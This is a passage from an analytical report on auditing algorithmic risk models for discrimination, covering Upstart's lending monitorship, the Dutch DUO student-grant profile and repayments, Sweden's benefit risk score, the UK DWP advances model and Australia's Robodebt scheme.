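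Upstart looks at the last column. Some batches are harder to predict than others, but the alternative does worse on every batch, by nearly the same amount. The difference is clearly real, so Upstart rejects the alternative.

The monitor's best argument is that a real difference can still be too small to matter. When Upstart puts a model into use, it accepts that performance may turn out anywhere within that interval. The company can then hardly claim that a fairer model likely to perform within the same interval fails to meet its needs. Under the official commentary on the lending rules, the test was whether a less harmful practice could "reasonably" serve the need as well, which suggests some tolerance. Some lenders already accept a drop of up to 5% on a standard accuracy measure. Because developers have tuned the baseline to score as high as possible, nearly any alternative will score a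 little lower. A lender that insists on equal performance can therefore run an elaborate search at every update without ever adopting an alternative.

The monitor also had some experimental evidence that small differences in testing can disappear in use. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of the five batches. However, the monitor had chosen which variables to drop using data that ran to 2021, so the alternative had indirectly benefited from information about the later loans.

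Upstart's best argument is that its comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate. Testing both models on the same batches cancels out differences in how difficult the batches are, and those differences make up most of the monitor's interval. The interval also depends on the number of batches. In the real case it was plus or minus 10 points with five batches, but it would have shrunk to about plus or minus 5 points with the 15 batches Upstart normally uses, so Model 2 would only just have qualified. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, but it is strange for a lender's duty to borrowers to depend on the number of batches at all.

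Upstart also sells accuracy, and its partners can take their capital elsewhere if loans perform worse than expected. The estimated 3.6% fall in profit under Model 2 may not be trivial. The company usually requires an improvement of at least one point before it pays for a model update, so a loss of 4.8 points is hard to dismiss.

The difference seems to have been real, as Upstart argued, but the monitor seems right that this doesn't settle whether it was acceptable. They needed to agree on how much accuracy, or better still how much profit, a lender should give up for a given reduction in the gap, which can't be determined by statistics. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, or might require a lender to give up more than the monitor had proposed.

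Upstart suggested a separate programme offering lower rates to applicants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the advocacy groups and the monitor declined to endorse it. Upstart also maintained that its own approach could reduce gaps substantially, though the monitor hadn't verified this. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. The monitor had published four reports instead of the eight it originally scheduled.

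### Enforcement since 2025

The groups' leverage over Upstart came from the possibility of a disparate impact lawsuit, and the federal government has since turned against such cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and to review pending disparate impact cases. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop checking for disparate impact.

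The CFPB reversed its position. In 2023, as Relman Colfax noted, one of its senior officials called rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives "a critical component" of compliance. In November 2025, the bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Under that reading, the act doesn't require a company like Upstart to look for a fairer model, however large the gap. The ban on using race or a close stand-in for it would remain, but the monitor's audit found no problem of that kind. The Fair Housing Act prohibits disparate impact, but it doesn't apply to most personal loans.

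State officials can still bring cases under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest's model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Regulators had objected to this variable long before. According to Relman Colfax's first report, in 2007 New York's attorney general compared it to redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, and in 2014 a federal bank regulator barred Sallie Mae's bank from using it.

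Earnest also agreed to set up regular fair lending tests and controls for its models. If it doesn't, Massachusetts can take it to court. The two advocacy groups could not take Upstart to court when it rejected the monitor's recommendation.

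## Dutch student grants: measuring bias and paying people back

Dutch officials began looking for discrimination in their own systems because of the childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare allowance, which left families deep in debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The tax administration's risk model used Dutch citizenship as a variable, and Amnesty International called this racial profiling, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. After the scandal emerged, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, reviewed its own fraud checks, but only for direct discrimination, meaning the use of a characteristic such as ethnicity itself. It found none and kept its risk profile for several more years.

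### From points to a home visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. Some claimed it while still living at home, and in 2007 investigators in Twente told the government that they kept finding such cases. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) describes how DUO, the agency that administers the grants, then built a risk profile with the investigators. They relied on experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students, such as families whose children had registered at each other's addresses. In 2010 DUO set the profile's weights using data on 934 students, without documenting its reasoning. It began using the profile nationally in 2012.

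The formula fits on one line:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for higher vocational levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. Students got more points for being younger and for living closer to their parents. The correction added as many as 30 points, depending on how old students were when they left home and when they moved to their current address.

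Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the full points table. For a 19-year-old with no correction, it gives these scores:

| Distance from parents | Lowest vocational levels | Research university |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 76 |
| 5 to 10 km | 78 | 52 |
| 20 to 50 km | 30 | 20 |

DUO classed a score of 60 or more as high risk. A 19-year-old living seven kilometres from their parents was therefore high risk at a vocational college but medium risk at a research university. If DUO didn't know where the parents lived, it gave a score of zero and classed the risk as "unknown".

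A DUO employee decided whom to check by going through a regional list, roughly from the highest score down. Staff were instructed to exclude couples, single parents and residents of student houses, among others, and to look for students registered close to their parents, students in homes with less than 12 square metres per resident, and those with a very long journey to college. They could also see each student's name. The number of visits depended on how many the contracted investigators could carry out. An investigator visited the address or questioned the neighbours, and DUO used the report to decide whether to reclaim money and impose a fine.

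### Two audits with incomplete records

Dutch news organisations asked lawyers about their DUO fraud cases and reported in June 2023 that 367 of the 376 students involved had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the use of the profile, and DUO switched to checking a random sample. The ministry hired the consultancy PwC to investigate, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias.

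PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation of misuse of the grant, drew on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents. It found no risk analysis behind the profile, no formal validation by an expert and no evaluation of how the profile worked. DUO's yearly reports to the ministry were mostly about money. Nobody could reproduce the manual selection, and some of the original analyses no longer existed because their retention period had expired.

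Neither auditor initially had data on students' backgrounds. PwC used the 80% rule from US employment law, but had to treat students living in areas with many residents of migrant origin as the minority group. This is a crude substitute, since many students in such areas have Dutch parents and many students with migrant parents live elsewhere. Such misclassification tends to make a gap look smaller than it is. PwC concluded only that students from these neighbourhoods had plausibly faced more checks than the profile would predict.

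Algorithm Audit tested whether the profile's criteria predicted abuse, using two random samples of students whom DUO had checked regardless of their scores (387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017). It found too little support for using education or age. Distance did predict abuse, but only in certain ranges.

The samples were small. DUO found abuse in 3.6% of the first and 3.8% of the second, or about 14 and 11 students. An auditor can't prove with so few cases that education doesn't help predict abuse, and Algorithm Audit acknowledged that a larger sample might change the result. But DUO was responsible for justifying the criteria, and it had used them for a decade without showing that they worked.

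The selection process as a whole looked effective. DUO established abuse by 39% of the students it selected in 2014, about ten times the rate in the random sample. That figure reflects the score and the manual selection combined, so it is weak evidence of how well either worked alone. It also relies on DUO's own conclusions, and Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four of their court cases.

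DUO's data team supplied the wrong data for the audit. Files meant to cover only 2014 and 2019 also contained records from 2013 and 2018. Algorithm Audit had already published a version of its report when the error emerged, and had to correct its analysis.

### Adding migration background

DUO got the missing information in May 2024 from Statistics Netherlands, which has data on where residents and their parents were born. DUO had sent its records to the agency, which returned totals for 1,401 groups of students, such as everyone in a given risk category whom DUO had selected for a check. The agency rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so DUO and its auditor could measure the gaps without learning any individual's background.

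Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students who received the grant in February 2014 through each step. The last column gives the share with a non-European migration background, meaning they were born outside Europe or have at least one parent who was.

| Step | Students | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Classed as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
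| Visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no abuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Abuse established | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be classified as high risk and 6.2 times as likely to get a visit. About 3.2% of them got one, compared with 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. They were also three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing.

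The table also implies that DUO established abuse after about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and 16% of its visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the first group's large share of the penalties mostly to excessive checking. More checks produce more penalties, but they don't explain why a larger share of the visits led to one. If anything, checking a group more heavily should lower that share, because the extra visits go to less suspicious cases.

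Abuse may have been more common in this group, staff may have picked out the right cases more accurately, or DUO may have been quicker to conclude that these students were lying. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Algorithm Audit said that the random sample was too small to compare abuse between groups, and the organisation could not examine whether the visits were biased. Even if abuse was more common, honest students in this group were still much more likely to have their homes inspected.

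### Why the profile didn't need an ethnic variable

Level of education and distance from parents were proxies for migration background. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at research universities. The share was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. A formula that gave extra points to vocational students and those living near their parents was therefore bound to give more points to students with a non-European background.

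Age worked in the opposite direction. Older students were more likely to have a non-European background, and the profile gave them fewer points. According to Algorithm Audit, this was not enough to cancel out the other two.

The manual selection widened the gap further. Among students the profile had classed as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it didn't investigate what caused this gap. The instructions given to staff probably account for some of it. Living near their parents had already raised students' risk scores, and staff were then told to look for students who did, so the same factor counted twice. In 2014, students who lived in the same postcode area as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as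 likely to get a visit.

The exemption for student houses may have contributed too. DUO introduced it after checking 366 residents of student houses in Groningen in 2013 and finding little abuse. Checks in student houses were also legally and practically difficult. These were sensible reasons, but if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in student houses, the exemption shifted visits towards students of non-Dutch origin.

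An audit of the score alone would have missed much of this. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be classed as high risk, yet 3.6 times as likely to be selected. The first figure is low mainly because DUO often didn't know where the parents of students born abroad lived, so many of those students had a score of zero. Combining them with students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents hid the fact that the second group was still overrepresented in the highest risk categories, as it had been in 2014.

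Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. Their software sorts students into clusters and looks for one that the profile flags unusually often. In the 2014 data, it found a cluster of mostly vocational students and students living near home, 50% of whom the profile rated as high risk. They estimated from the national statistics that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two clusters.

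This is useful for prompting further questions but less impressive as a discovery, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores and so mostly reproduced the points table. The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings, and they showed that the profile singled out vocational students who lived near home. Somebody still had to ask who those students were. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, journalists, lawyers, government auditors or campaigners had warned DUO about possible bias in the criteria, though PwC found two appeals in eleven years that raised profiling. DUO handled objections on paper, which made it hard to search them for patterns.

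### Repaying everyone

In March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. European law allows a neutral rule with unequal effects if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but DUO couldn't show that its criteria were suitable for preventing it. The Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the profile was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, as Computable reported. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the profiling discrimination on grounds of both race and socio-economic status. The socio-economic ground also covers vocational students of Dutch origin.

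The penalties were still unresolved after the apology. In October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because discrimination had affected the decision to check that student. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled the penalty. About 80 similar cases were pending, and the government expected to lose them.

The following month, the new education minister, Eppo Bruins, announced in a letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment order that had resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This covered about 10,000 students, who would not have to apply. He put the cost at €47 million, or about €4,700 per student, plus €14 million for administration.

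Bruins acknowledged that DUO would also be paying people who had deliberately cheated, which he called undesirable. The alternative was to establish where each student had lived up to twelve years earlier without using evidence from the visits, which he considered impossible. Leaving students to reopen their cases one by one would have cost more and favoured those who could find a lawyer. Given that every penalty had the same legal defect, repaying the whole group seems right to me, but only because every workable alternative was worse for honest students.

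Unlike Sweden, which withdrew a benefits risk model without redress, the Netherlands then went beyond returning the money. In the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter of April 2026, a later education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable for the harm its decisions had caused. Many former students had told the government that the penalties had damaged their mental health. She set out three groups:

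| Group | People | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited and penalised | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest |
| Visited but not penalised | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited during trials in 2009–2012 | At most 4,000 | Either of the above, on request |

People who were penalised can refuse the €2,000 and ask for an individual assessment. They then have to prove their losses, may receive less, and can't go back to the standard offer. The state pays for independent legal advice. DUO handles the claims itself, although some former students doubt it can be objective.

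The Dutch Ministry of Education expects this second scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Administration would cost considerably more than the payments to the first two groups, which would total about €26 million before interest if everybody in them took the standard offer. Together, the two schemes come to €141 million.

Repayments began in September 2025. The ministry expects DUO to finish reversing the penalties in 2028 and to settle the last claims in 2030, seven years after it stopped using the profile. DUO has no accurate list of the students it visited during the trials, which are the earliest cases, so those students have to come forward themselves.

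DUO still has to check where students live, and the ministry is designing a new procedure. Bruins did not rule out another risk profile, because he thought targeted checks were probably necessary. He promised to first test any proposed criteria for links with migration background, to have an independent expert examine the algorithm, and to review its legality periodically once it was in use.

### Other Dutch algorithms, and a pilot that tested first

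The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* had argued that government algorithms need stricter standards as they become more complex and staff become less involved in decisions. DUO's profile was simple, with three main inputs, and staff chose every visit, but neither fact gave much protection against bias.

In 2022 the court examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Its criteria covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, with ethical questions included in each area. Only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur. In a wider survey in 2024, the court counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

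The Dutch Ministry of Education said that the outside investigation of DUO's checks took about half a year to establish indirect discrimination in a single process, and that examining all the processes thoroughly would take several years.

Amsterdam tried to avoid the problem by testing before deployment. Its Smart Check model was meant to identify welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city left out nationality and other obvious proxies, consulted outside experts and a council representing benefit recipients, and tested the model for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap.

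The city then tried the model on real applications for about three months in 2023. A later investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw found that the bias had returned in a different direction: the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The council of benefit recipients had opposed the project throughout, partly because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, which no adjustment to the model could have resolved.

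Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check later that year. Early oversight had not produced a model that worked, but the city learned this from a three-month pilot, whereas DUO had used its profile for eleven years.

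## Swedish benefit checks: nine years from first warning to withdrawal

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine-learning risk score in 2013. One of the benefits it covered pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The agency had automated that benefit in 2005, according to *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), its report to the government on its use of data and AI. The computer approved and paid any application that was complete and met the rules. The risk score selected applications for closer checks, some of which took place before payment, so a parent could be left waiting for the money.

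Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system* reports that ordinary caseworkers handled cases with lower scores, without presuming bad intent. Cases with the highest scores went to a control department that investigates suspected crime. Its staff could go through applicants' social media accounts, obtain data from their bank or their child's school, and interview their neighbours.

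### Warnings in 2016, 2018 and 2020

Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, found that a Swedish government committee on privacy had raised a general objection to scoring people in 2016, calling the practice "citizen profiling". The first known test of the model's results came in 2018 from the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, a separate state body that supervises the agency.

The inspectorate compared each group's share of the mistakes found in random checks with its share of the mistakes found in checks the model had chosen. The shares differed, so the inspectorate concluded that the model in its current design failed to treat people equally. The agency called the analysis flawed and questioned whether this was an accepted way to test equal treatment. The objection had merit, since a model can catch more of one group's mistakes simply because they are easier to predict.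 But the agency did not run a better test and publish the results, although it had the data to do so.

In 2020 the agency's data protection officer, whose job was to check its compliance with privacy law, warned that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people. If the officer was right, the entire system violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The inspectorate and the officer could only advise, and the agency kept using the model.

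### Getting the data from the inspectorate

Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its algorithms in October 2021. Over the next three years, Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent dozens of freedom-of-information requests and went to court twice. The agency refused to say even how many people its models had flagged. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency told them the figures were confidential.

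They eventually asked the inspectorate for the data behind its 2018 report, and the inspectorate released the dataset the agency had refused to provide.

The dataset covered 6,129 people whose applications the agency had investigated in 2017, and showed whether each investigation had found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The data came in five versions, each with one characteristic, such as sex or income. The reporters couldn't link the versions, so they couldn't check, for example, whether the model particularly disadvantaged women born abroad. They never saw the model or the list of variables it used.

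The random checks made the audit possible because they let the reporters estimate how common mistakes were among all applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, about 978,000 people applied for the benefit in 2017, and men made up 43.94% of the random sample, which suggests about 430,000 male applicants. The reporters multiplied that number by the share of randomly checked men who had made a mistake to estimate how many men overall had made one, and how many had not. They did the same for every other group.

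They used six fairness measures. Three of them appear below as ratios, where 1 would mean equal treatment:

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people who made no mistake | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

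A person has a foreign background if they, or both of their parents, were born abroad. All four disadvantaged groups also made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people who had made mistakes. The model was more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners.

The evidence is clearest for women. Random checks found that they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often.

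The other three groups are harder to judge because their hit rates were higher. Investigators were more likely to find a mistake when the model selected someone with a foreign background than when it selected someone with a Swedish background. An official who cares mainly about hit rates could conclude that the model should have selected even more people with a foreign background. But hit rates and false positive rates conflict here too, and honest applicants with a foreign background could object that they were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as honest applicants with a Swedish background.

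The model's cutoff was so high that it selected only about one applicant in 190. This may have enlarged the gaps, because a small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in selection rates when the cutoff is high. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A cutoff that selects 0.47% of the first group then selects 1.07% of the second, or 2.3 times as many. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether this happened, because the scores are secret.

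The data had other limits. A mistake isn't necessarily fraud, and the agency's own staff decided what counted as a mistake. The figures were seven years old when the reporters published them in November 2024, and the agency refused to release newer ones.

### A fairness test that was hard to fail

After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed its own procedure for testing equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of it:

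1. Compare a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. The model passes unless the share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points.
2. If it fails, compare the group's share of the people selected with its share of the correct selections. The model passes unless they differ by more than 10 percentage points.
3. If it fails again, the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

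Both thresholds are very generous. Men were 44% of the random sample, so the model would pass the first step until men fell to 22% of the people it selected, or about one man for every three and a half women.

The second step can miss large differences in accuracy. Suppose the model selects 60 women, 30% of them correctly, and 40 men, 45% of them correctly. That makes 18 correct selections in each group. Women are 60% of all selections and 50% of the correct ones, a difference of exactly 10 points, so the model passes.

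The reporters ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. Only education failed the first step, because the share of graduates had halved. Every group passed the second. Under this procedure, the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

### The agency's defence

The agency didn't dispute the reporters' calculations. Anders Viseth, its head of analytics, told them the agency didn't consider selection a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the system complied fully with Swedish law, that being flagged didn't automatically lead to an investigation, and that people entitled to a benefit would get it either way.

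That last point suggests that the typical harm was smaller than in the Netherlands, where DUO fined students and reclaimed their grants. But some parents couldn't pay for essentials while they waited, and Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) maintains that the highest scores did lead automatically to a fraud investigation. When asked why it had a procedure for selecting people equally if selection did them no harm, the agency replied only that the procedure was "appropriate".

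The agency justified its secrecy by arguing that fraudsters could use details of the system to avoid detection, and an administrative court of appeal in Stockholm agreed. The argument is reasonable for some details. For instance, if parents knew that the model looked for claims of five days or more, dishonest parents would claim four days.

The argument that disclosure helps applicants avoid checks is much weaker for results broken down by sex or country of birth, which applicants can't change to avoid a check. The inspectorate had published such results in 2018. Even publishing the selection criteria doesn't necessarily make checks useless. DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, and in 2014 its selected visits still found abuse far more often than random visits did.

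The agency also pointed to the scale of fraud, estimating that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year in this benefit, 800 million of it to people who cheated deliberately. Lighthouse Reports found that the 800 million figure came from a random sample in which caseworkers had counted the wrongly paid days without investigating intent. The agency labelled every application with two or more such days as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the share of incorrect applications it classed as deliberate would have fallen from nearly a quarter to just over 6%. The agency wouldn't explain why it had chosen two, again because doing so might help fraudsters.

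Few cases ended in a conviction. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These numbers probably understate deliberate fraud because it is hard to prove, but counting days with errors doesn't measure it either.

### The inspection and the withdrawal

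On the day the reporters published, Amnesty International called for an immediate end to the system. Six months later the agency was still using machine learning to produce risk profiles, though only "to a limited extent", as Försäkringskassan (2025) told the government.

On 19 June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection, citing the Lighthouse article. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), asked what personal data the agency used to select parents for checks, how many people this affected, and whether the agency had assessed the risks to their privacy. More specific questions about legality would follow. The letter noted that IMY could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine, and told the agency to base its answers on its current practice.

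The agency had stopped using the machine-learning profile just over a month before it replied on 5 September, and it had no plans to resume. IMY closed the case on 18 November. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that IMY saw no reason to investigate further because the data processing it had meant to examine had ended.

The agency explained the withdrawal differently, telling Computer Weekly in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that it had stopped using the profile in order to assess its compliance with the EU's AI Act. The agency added that it now received absence data from employers and expected checks based on this data to be fairly accurate. The new data is a good reason to drop a risk score, because an employer's records can show whether a parent was at work on a given day. But the agency had used the score for twelve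 years and withdrew it within about seven weeks of the letter, so the inspection probably had some influence.

The authority closed the case without answering the data protection officer's question from 2020. It didn't decide whether the agency had a legal basis for profiling parents, and it made no finding on discrimination. It had limited reason to spend staff time on a system that was no longer running. But closing such cases means an operator under inspection can avoid a ruling on years of past use by switching the system off before the inspectors reach the difficult questions.

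Without a ruling, it is also unclear what the agency owes the people it investigated. In the Netherlands, findings of unlawful discrimination came before the repayments. Swedish parents would have to prove unlawful discrimination themselves, and most of them don't know that an algorithm selected them. The agency could presumably identify them from its records, but the authority didn't ask it to.

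Risk profiling has continued in other forms. In March 2026 Försäkringskassan reported that it was comparing sickness benefit payments with employers' payroll reports to find overlaps. It was also piloting a new profile aimed at the 8% of people it believes are responsible for 80% of deliberate overpayments. It acknowledged that the AI Act's ban on social scoring limits the information such profiles can use, and said it assesses the risk of discrimination before deploying an AI system.

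The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they generally did not base their preventive measures on any analysis of where ethnic discrimination might occur in their decisions. Some agencies were unsure how to look for discrimination without breaking data protection rules. The government agreed that discrimination could go undetected and instructed the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies examine the risks.

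### A British model that stayed in use

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested its own model, found large gaps and kept using it. The model scores requests for advances, which people can borrow while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It has been in use since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

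An internal assessment by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department nevertheless had "no immediate concerns" about unfair treatment. The department released the assessment only after a freedom-of-information request, and blacked out which age groups and nationalities were affected, to stop people gaming the system.

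In July 2025 it published a new assessment with many of those details, which makes the earlier secrecy hard to justify. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. In this table, a referral is correct if a member of staff then refused the advance:

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
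| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |

The model did worst with older applicants, whom it referred more often and was right about less often. The hit rate was almost the same for non-UK and UK nationals, but because the model referred so many more non-UK nationals, wrong referrals were also at least 2.27 times as common among them. The department couldn't test for race, sex or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions.

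The department gave several reasons for continuing to use the model. A member of staff decides every referred request, without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent it. Some low-risk requests are mixed in, so staff can't assume that everyone they see is a suspect. Legitimate applicants whom the model refers typically wait one extra day. The model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks, and asking everyone for more evidence would delay all applicants. The department also promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps.

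These safeguards are better than those in Sweden, where the highest-scoring cases went straight to fraud investigators. But the model's benefits are modest. In April 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model was still in use and had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. The department wouldn't say whether this exceeded the model's cost. It had also withheld information from 17 fields of the model's official transparency record, again to prevent fraud. In July it sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which they published in September.

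Meanwhile, the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, had looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. It announced in August that it would take no further action, because classified information from the department had satisfied it that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor and that there were effective safeguards (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). But DUO's profile didn't use ethnicity either, and leaving nationality out doesn't explain why the British model referred foreign nationals more than twice as often.

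## Australia's Robodebt: an ombudsman's inquiry that did not stop it

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services billed current and former benefit recipients for debts it had no legal power to claim. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put their number at about 433,000. The scheme used no machine learning, and its formula was simpler than the Dutch points table. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined it in early 2017, a few months after the department fully automated it. Like the British watchdog that accepted the DWP's assurances, he relied on officials to tell him what they knew, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

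### A year's income divided by 26

A person's entitlement to these benefits depends on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office normally has only annual income totals. The department compared those totals with the income people had declared and, if they didn't match, could spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year (all amounts are in Australian dollars), then loses her job and spends the other half on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer's dates cover the whole year, the system divides her $13,000 in earnings by 26 and gets $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $6,500 while on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight and bills her for $2,600, although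 she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, and it can favour recipients whose earnings vary. Under the same invented rule, someone who is on benefit all year and earns $200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $50 every second fortnight, but would lose nothing if their earnings were averaged to $100. Averaging caused problems because many recipients did casual or part-year work.

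The department had used averages before, but only as a last resort. The Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), describes the older process. Data matching produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Internal guidelines allowed staff to average annual income only when "every possible means" of finding the real figures had failed, and warned that the result might be wrong.

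In 2015 staff stopped asking employers for records, and in 2016 the department automated the letters and most of the calculations. It expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, roughly forty times as many as before.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt. They had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income, and until January 2017 the letter didn't give a phone number for the compliance team. The software averaged the income of anyone who didn't reply, left some fortnights blank, or accepted the annual total because it was correct. Some debts dated from 2010–11, although the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years.

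Glenn describes the case of Ms H, who left a job in November 2010, moved and then claimed benefits. The tax data showed her in that job all year, and she got a bill for $5,874.53. The business had since changed hands several times, and she couldn't get payslips. Staff told her that she was responsible for contacting her former employer. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

### What the Ombudsman examined

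Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, opened the investigation on his own initiative after a surge in complaints. His staff questioned the department, read internal documents and followed up individual cases. He criticised the department's planning, its letters and its demand for evidence from years earlier. He also found that the department had never estimated how many debts would be too high, and suggested that it test a large sample of them.

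The ombudsman's eight recommendations were mostly about helping people use the system. He recommended that the department write clearer letters and website messages, help people obtain evidence, train its staff, offer assistance to more vulnerable people and reconsider some of the 10% recovery fees it had added to debts. He also recommended that it evaluate the system before expanding it and consider how to reduce the risk of collecting too much.

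An audit of a process like this one can establish whether people understand the letters and whether the software follows its rules, but not whether the resulting debts are correct or whether the law allows the department to claim them. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time, a standard that the $2,600 bill in the example also meets.

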